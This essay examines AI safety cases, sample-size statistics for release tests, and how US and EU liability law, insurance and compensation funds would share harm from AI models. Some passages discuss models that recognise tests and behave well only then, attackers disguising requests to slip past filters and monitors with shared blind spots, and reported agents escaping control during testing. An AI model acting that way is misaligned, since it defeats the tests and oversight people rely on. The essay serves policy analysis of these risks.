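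The 80% should also be the regulator's belief after seeing the result, because a clean result can cast doubt on a test. Suppose there is a 20% chance beforehand that the model recognises tests and always behaves well in them. Otherwise, the test works, and the model is equally likely to be harmless or to fail on 1% of prompts. A model that doesn't recognise the test would pass all 299 prompts about 52% of the time, while a model that recognises it would always pass. After a clean result, the chance that the model recognised the test rises from 20% to 32%.

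### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the system and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. It also includes arguments for why the evidence supports each smaller claim and why the smaller claims together establish the main one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example whose main claim is that releasing a model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The two smaller claims are that the model would not make conventional attackers more effective and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

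Feakins and colleagues criticise the original version of this example because it supports the second claim with evidence but no argument. A clean test result has the same gap if the developer presents it without an argument. It may show that the model solved none of 299 hacking tasks, but the developer still has to explain why a model that fails those tasks couldn't help with a kind of attack nobody has tried.

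Confidence in such a case can mean the probability that the argument adequately supports its claim. Barrett and colleagues calculated it in two ways for a fragment of the cyber case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. One method multiplies the probabilities of the parts, which assumes that they are independent. The other adds up the doubt in each part, which gives an upper limit on the overall doubt whether or not the parts are independent. Seven parts with 0.7% doubt each leave at most 4.9% overall. By either method, 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each part. With only 95% confidence in each part, multiplication would give 70% for the fragment.

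Sampling can reach 99.3% confidence with fairly few extra tests. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes 494 prompts without a failure, instead of the 299 needed for 95% confidence. Judgements about the future, such as what attackers will try next year, are harder. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% confidence in those, though they note that a case might do better if several different arguments supported the same claim.

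### A test, a filter and monitoring

Suppose a developer wants to claim that at most 1 in 10,000 requests for help with a cyberattack produce a harmful answer that its safeguards neither stop nor detect. Its tests suggest the model answers at most 1 in 100 such requests harmfully. A filter misses at most 1 in 10 harmful answers, and so does a monitoring system that checks conversations afterwards. Multiplying the three rates gives at most 1 in 10,000.

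The multiplication is valid only if monitoring catches the answers the filter missed as often as it catches harmful answers in general. If it misses half of them, there are 500 undetected answers per million requests. If the two systems miss the same answers, there are 1,000, and monitoring has added nothing. Their misses could easily overlap this way if both use similar language models. An attacker who finds a way to disguise requests that gets past the model, the filter and monitoring can use it every time, so that person's chance of success is higher than the 1-in-10,000 average.

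The developer can list each part of the argument with the doubt that remains. The first three doubts below come from sampling, and the others are invented judgements:

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers at most 1 in 100 requests harmfully | 408 prompts, no harmful answers | 1.7% |
| The filter misses at most 1 in 10 harmful answers | 39 harmful answers, all blocked | 1.7% |
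| Monitoring misses at most 1 in 10 harmful answers | 39 harmful answers, all detected | 1.7% |
| The test material resembles real use | Comparison with records of use | 10% |
| The model behaves the same when it notices a test | Matched tests with and without signs of testing | 10% |
| Monitoring works as well on answers the filter missed | The two systems have different designs | 20% |

The doubts add up to 45%, so the evidence supports the claim with at least 55% confidence. If the doubts are independent, multiplying the confidence in each part gives about 62% overall. Unlimited testing of the first three parts would remove only five of the 45 points of doubt.

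Testing monitoring on answers that had already got past the filter would remove the last doubt and raise the 55% to 75%. But at the rates in the table, testers would need about 39,000 requests to collect 39 such answers. They could collect them faster from a version without safeguards, but they would then have to argue that its answers resemble the real model's.

The developer could also make a weaker claim, which Barrett and colleagues point out may deserve more confidence. If the developer claims only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests produce a harmful answer that gets past the filter, it no longer needs the two parts about monitoring, and the confidence rises to about 77%.

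### Discipline or false precision

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but they still recommend trying, because the process makes people write down their doubts and shows which ones matter most, as the table above does. They also propose choosing which doubt to tackle first based on how likely it is to be justified, how much it would weaken the case and how much work it would take to resolve.

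The objection is that small differences in the inputs greatly change the result. If an expert gives each of seven parts a probability of 95%, the product is 70%, but at 99% each it is 93%. Few people can reliably tell 95% from 99% when judging how next year's attackers will behave. A developer that wants approval can raise each estimate a little, and no single change will look unreasonable.

To make the estimates easier for outsiders to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts in a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgements. But models with similar training may share the same mistaken view, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

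When a safety case avoids numbers, readers can see whether a risk has risen or fallen but not by how much. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1, for example, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" rather than "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz complains that such judgements are still "a function of vibes", although most of the resulting decisions have been good.

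The figures are useful for finding the weakest part of an argument and for showing that more prompts won't fix it, but they aren't reliable enough to serve as a pass mark. If a regulator required 95% confidence in the whole case, developers would probably supply estimates that multiply to 95%. The regulator should instead ask for ranges and reasons, and check whether the conclusion still holds at the pessimistic end of each range.

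### Fixed minimums or a judgement of the whole case

Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety cases into fixed standards. Safety cases come from a style of regulation that sets goals and lets each developer argue how it has met them. The argument develops from design until the system is retired. In their comparison, an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because test planes didn't crash. A rule that required only 299 clean prompts would not cover how the developer trained the model or how the developer will respond when something goes wrong.

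Judging the safety case as a whole can also fail. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. In a long, well-written case, readers could miss that the central test used 30 prompts. Without a minimum sample size, the regulator would have to argue over whether each test was adequate with a developer that has more staff and knows the model better.

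The regulator should therefore set minimum statistical requirements for claims that can be tested by counting outcomes, and consider a safety case only if it meets them. A developer that did not meet them would have to do more testing or make a weaker claim. One that did would still have to defend its assumptions, and the regulator could refuse approval if the argument was poor. Similarly, nuclear regulators accept a 95% level for a calculated temperature but also require operators to justify the simulation behind it.

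Barrett and colleagues recommend external challengers whose job is to find flaws in the safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The challengers should be able to run their own tests, including ones the developer hasn't seen. When the model, its tools or its safeguards change, the developer should say which parts of the argument the change affects and repeat the tests that support them.

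## Who bears the residual risk

In a factory contract, the consumer's risk falls on a buyer who agreed to the sampling plan and can return bad goods. Much of the harm from an AI model falls on people who never agreed to bear it. If a fraudster uses a model to empty someone's bank account, the victim didn't choose the model, the failure-rate limit or the confidence level, and may never learn that a model was involved. A regulator that sets a limit above zero accepts some of these losses on other people's behalf, so the law has to settle who pays for them.

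### Harm within the limit and harm from a wrong approval

Suppose the limit is 1 harmful answer per 100 harmful requests, and a model receives 100,000 such requests. By setting that limit, the regulator accepted up to 1,000 harmful answers. A model that exceeds the limit but wrongly passes the test will give more than anyone accepted.

Bad luck in sampling adds few harmful answers to the total, because a model far above the limit almost never passes the 299-prompt test and one just above it does little extra harm. The expected excess peaks at about six harmful answers, for a model that fails 1.33% of the time. Such a model would give 330 more harmful answers than the limit allows, but it has only a 1.8% chance of passing. Wrong assumptions behind the test can add far more. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test but fails on 5% of real requests will probably pass and then give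 4,000 more harmful answers than the limit allows.

There is a good case for treating harm within the accepted limit differently from harm beyond it. Harm within the limit results from a public decision that benefits the developer and its customers, so they could reasonably share the cost. The developer knows most about whether its tests resemble real use, so it should pay for harm beyond the limit. But a court can't tell whether a particular injury was among the 1,000 accepted failures or the extra ones. A simpler rule would make the developer liable for all of the harm and let it pass the predictable part of the cost on to customers in its prices.

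### What approval does to an injured person's claim

In the US, the right to damages for an injury comes mostly from state law. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Four Supreme Court cases about medical products show that whether it does depends heavily on the wording of the approval law.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery after the doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The FDA had approved the catheter under its most demanding review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. The law on medical devices bars states from adding their own safety requirements, and the Supreme Court held that a damages claim imposes such a requirement. Patients can still sue a maker that broke the FDA's rules.

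*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) had the opposite outcome. The Court let stand a jury award to Diana Levine, a musician who lost a forearm after an anti-nausea drug entered an artery during an injection. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the jury found its warning too weak. The drug law had no clause like the one for devices, and the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

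Makers of generic drugs have to copy the original's label and active ingredient. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court therefore held that patients who had developed a movement disorder couldn't sue generic makers for inadequate warnings. It acknowledged that they could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name drug. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), a generic painkiller caused a reaction that destroyed much of Karen Bartlett's skin and left her nearly blind. The Court threw out the $21 million a jury had awarded her, because the maker couldn't lawfully change the drug or its label. These patients bore losses that a brand-name maker might have had to pay.

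In the drug cases, the result depended on whether the company could make its product safer without permission. An AI developer is closer to the brand-name maker, because it can often add a filter within days. A rule that barred any change to an approved model until the regulator had tested it would make the developer more like the generic makers. The regulator should therefore let developers tighten safeguards immediately, and require new tests only for changes that could raise the failure rate. A business that rents a model and can't alter it might also try the generic makers' argument.

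Protection from liability also depends on how deep the review was. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court refused to shield the manufacturer of a device that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one, after a review that took about 20 hours. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped outside testing because its model was "similarly safe or safer" would have a weak claim to protection.

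### The case for a compliance defence, and the case against

A compliance defence protects a company from some or all liability if its product met the official standard. Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate could become a benchmark in court, as accepted risk levels have in aviation and pharmaceuticals, but leave the consequences for liability to others. The comparison with pharmaceuticals gives developers limited comfort, because the company in *Wyeth* had FDA approval and still had to pay damages.

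The main argument for the defence is that a regulator weighs the benefits to everyone who uses a product, while a jury sees one injured person. The majority in *Riegel* made this point about medical devices. If the regulator accepts 1 failure in 10,000 but courts award damages for every failure, developers might withdraw useful models or make them refuse too many legitimate requests. Juries could also set conflicting standards for the same model.

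However, a release standard is only a minimum. Models with failure rates of 1 in 110 and 1 in 10,000 both meet a limit of 1 in 100. Over a million harmful requests, the first would give about 9,100 harmful answers and the second about 100, yet a full defence for meeting the limit would protect both developers equally. The regulator may also lack information that the company has. The Court in *Wyeth* noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits can uncover dangers the agency doesn't know about.

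Most American courts treat a product's compliance with safety rules as evidence that it was safe enough, but not as proof. Texas goes further and presumes that a product was not defective if it met a mandatory federal safety standard. The injured person can defeat the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the maker withheld relevant information. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would have courts consider the adequacy of a developer's pre-deployment testing when deciding whether a frontier model is defective.

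A better compromise would protect developers of approved models from punitive damages but leave them liable for compensating victims. Several states, including New Jersey and Ohio, already limit punitive damages for FDA-approved drugs. An honest developer could then estimate its liability from the failure rate. A developer that hid a failed test should lose this protection. The law would have to say so explicitly, because in 2001 the Supreme Court barred patients from suing over a company's alleged deception of the FDA.

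### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Meeting safety rules doesn't excuse a maker unless the rules caused the defect. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes that it was defective.

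Under the directive's development-risk defence, a maker can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, not just its own knowledge, wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Member states can remove the defence in some circumstances.

Test results could make this defence harder to use. In a 2001 English case under the previous directive, patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood service knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period had no way to tell which bags were infected. The judge rejected the defence because the risk was known, even though nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag. An AI developer that publishes an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the rate of harmful answers has acknowledged that they may occur. By this reasoning, it couldn't call a harmful answer undiscoverable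 just because it didn't know which prompt would produce it. The defence is more plausible for an entirely new kind of failure.

The directive still doesn't cover many losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company would have to rely on other law. It's also unclear whether the directive covers harmful advice, because the EU's top court decided in 2021 that wrong health advice in a newspaper didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

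The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove claims based on fault, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents. The debate now includes harm done during testing, before a product is on sale.

### American lawsuits and the pending bills

The Trump administration has favoured liability over new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. But few precedents show who pays when an agent causes harm, or how careful a developer has to be. A model's behaviour depends on both the developer and the business or person using it, so each can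 blame the other.

State laws on frontier models add little for victims. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, these laws cap liability at between $1 million and $3 million, while a federal discussion draft would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day. The penalties go to governments, so they may deter developers but don't compensate anyone.

Several bills would change who can sue. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as an agent attacking another company's computers on its own initiative. It might not cover a model that helps a fraudster exactly as asked, or one that injures its own user. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release about the bill's outline from the Office of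 Rep. Sara Jacobs, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. Hashim and colleagues say that none of the three main bills overrides stronger state laws. After *Riegel* and *Wyeth*, it would be safer for any approval law to state expressly that damages claims survive.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal and civil penalties, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Under the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill reproduced by congress.wiki, a person who claims that a system's design was defective would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative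 design would have reduced the risk. Published failure rates would help a victim prove this if, for example, a similar model with an extra filter failed a tenth as often.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus restitution and any profits from the violations.

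The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total, and counting each of about 700 agents separately would cost them $3.5 million. Counting misleading statements to the public could produce a much larger penalty. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of deceptive communications about surgical mesh. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so even a full compliance defence tied to the approval of released models wouldn't have applied.

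### Pools, funds and insurance

American nuclear operators share their largest losses under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator pays up to about $158 million per reactor in yearly instalments, which adds roughly $15 billion across about 95 reactors. Operators owe nothing beyond this combined total, and Congress decides what to do about the remaining costs. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, well within the limits. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded 10 trillion yen, several times the American total.

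The pool also gives operators a reason to watch one another, since each could owe money for someone else's accident. After Three Mile Island, they set up an institute that inspects every plant. AI developers in a similar pool would have a reason to demand proper testing from their competitors.

Since 1988, a US fund has compensated people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents pays for the fund, which limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000 and has paid out about $5 billion. In return, vaccine makers have broad protection from lawsuits. The fund works partly because listed injuries are presumed to be caused by a vaccine if they appear within a set time. An AI fund could use records of what an agent did in the same way, but it would have trouble with harms such as fraud, where the victim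 rarely knows which model was used.

Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that a company can pay. California, for example, requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they could cover a $5 million judgment. An insurer may also demand better testing before it sells a policy, but only if it is willing to offer one. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI fault that caused 10,000 losses at once. The newspaper had earlier reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower.

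Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow these exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. If the exclusions were clear, businesses would at least know which losses they would have to pay themselves.

### Dividing a $20 million loss

Suppose landlords use an AI agent to handle repair requests. Each failure, such as ignoring a report of a gas leak, injures one tenant and costs $20,000 on average. The highest failure rate allowed is 1 in 100,000 requests. If the agent fails at exactly that rate and handles 100 million requests a year, the expected annual loss is 1,000 injuries and $20 million.

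In all three regimes below, tenants can trace 80% of the losses to the agent. Public health care and benefits cover a quarter of the losses that nobody else compensates.

- Under a full compliance defence, tenants can't sue the developer. They can sue landlords who were careless, and recover a quarter of the traceable losses. Landlords and their insurers each pay half.
- Under strict liability, the developer owes all traceable losses whether or not it was careless, and must carry insurance. It pays the first $7,500 of each claim and its insurer pays the rest.
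- Under a no-fault fund, tenants can't sue. The fund limits its awards, so it covers three-quarters of traceable losses. The developer and the landlords each pay a levy of 6 cents per request.

| Who pays | Compliance defence | Strict liability and insurance | No-fault fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0 | $6 million | $6 million |
| Landlords | $2 million | $0 | $6 million |
| Insurers | $2 million | $10 million | $0 |
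| State | $4 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Injured tenants | $12 million | $3 million | $6 million |

The table shows who pays each year's losses. Insurers recover their costs through premiums. The developer can raise its prices, so landlords and eventually tenants will pay some of the developer's share.

Suppose the developer could halve the failure rate by spending $2 million a year on more testing and repairs. To show the improvement at 95% confidence, it would need about 600,000 trials without a failure instead of 300,000. The total loss would fall by $10 million, so the spending is worthwhile for society.

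With a compliance defence, halving the failure rate saves the developer nothing, so it has no direct reason to go beyond the minimum. Landlords and their insurers would save $2 million between them and might pay more for a safer agent, but only if they could identify one from published results. Under strict liability, the developer would save $3 million on its share of claims, and up to $5 million more if its premium fell in line with the risk. The fund would cost the developer $6 million, the same as its share of claims under strict liability, but a flat levy gives it no reason to improve. If the levy followed each developer's own record, halving the failure rate would save the developer $3 million.

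The regimes also divide the loss differently when the approval was wrong. If the agent fails ten times as often in real use as the limit allows, the yearly loss is $200 million. Under the compliance defence, tenants bear $120 million and the developer still pays nothing. Under strict liability, traceable claims come to $160 million. If the insurance policy stops at $50 million, the developer owes the other $110 million, and tenants depend on its ability to pay. The fund owes $120 million but has collected only $12 million, so the state has to cover the gap or the fund has to cut awards.

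Strict liability with compulsory insurance is the best of the three for harms like this, because it compensates most of the loss and rewards the developer for doing better than the limit. A small fund could cover injuries that nobody can trace to a particular developer.

Liability can also discourage testing. If liability depends on whether a developer was careless, a test that revealed a problem before release becomes evidence against the developer, so it may prefer not to test. Strict liability weakens this incentive, because the developer owes compensation whether or not it knew about the problem. A duty to run and report certain tests also helps, because a developer can't then gain by skipping them.

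Models that anyone can download are harder to fit into these regimes. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would treat frontier developers as manufacturers unless a third party had substantially altered the AI model. It would also let a victim recover the full loss from any responsible party. But if an anonymous user removes a published model's safeguards, the exception could release the developer and leave the victim with nobody to sue.

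### Losses too large for any company to pay

Liability gives a company little reason to prevent harm that far exceeds what it could pay. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, and a court would value the loss at $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its expected cost is only $50 million a year. A safeguard that cost $200 million a year and halved the chance of an attack would prevent $500 million in expected harm but save the developer only $25 million.

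Insurance doesn't cover a gap of that size. A pool like the nuclear industry's would cover more, but there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise $790 million, less than the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic under California's law. To match the $15 billion from nuclear operators, each would have to promise $3 billion. Several developers might also face claims at once if attackers used the same method on all their models.

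The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages to make developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. Suppose an agent does $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The court would add the expected loss from the disaster, $100 million, to the $10 million in compensation. The developer would pay for catastrophic risk while it still had the money. But a jury would have to estimate the 1-in-10,000 figure with almost no data. And the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so Congress or the states might have to impose the charge as a fee instead.

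Victims and the state bear whatever losses the developers and their insurers can't pay. In the trillion-dollar example, that is $950 billion, and a government that promised to cover it would be providing free insurance worth $950 million a year. It could instead charge developers a fee, with a lower rate for those with stronger evidence of safety. The fee would depend on the probability of an attack, which nobody can measure. A fair fee would be $9.5 million if the probability were 1 in 100,000, and $9.5 billion if it were 1 in 100. Money also can't compensate the people an attack has killed, so paying the fee should never allow a developer to exceed the failure-rate limit.
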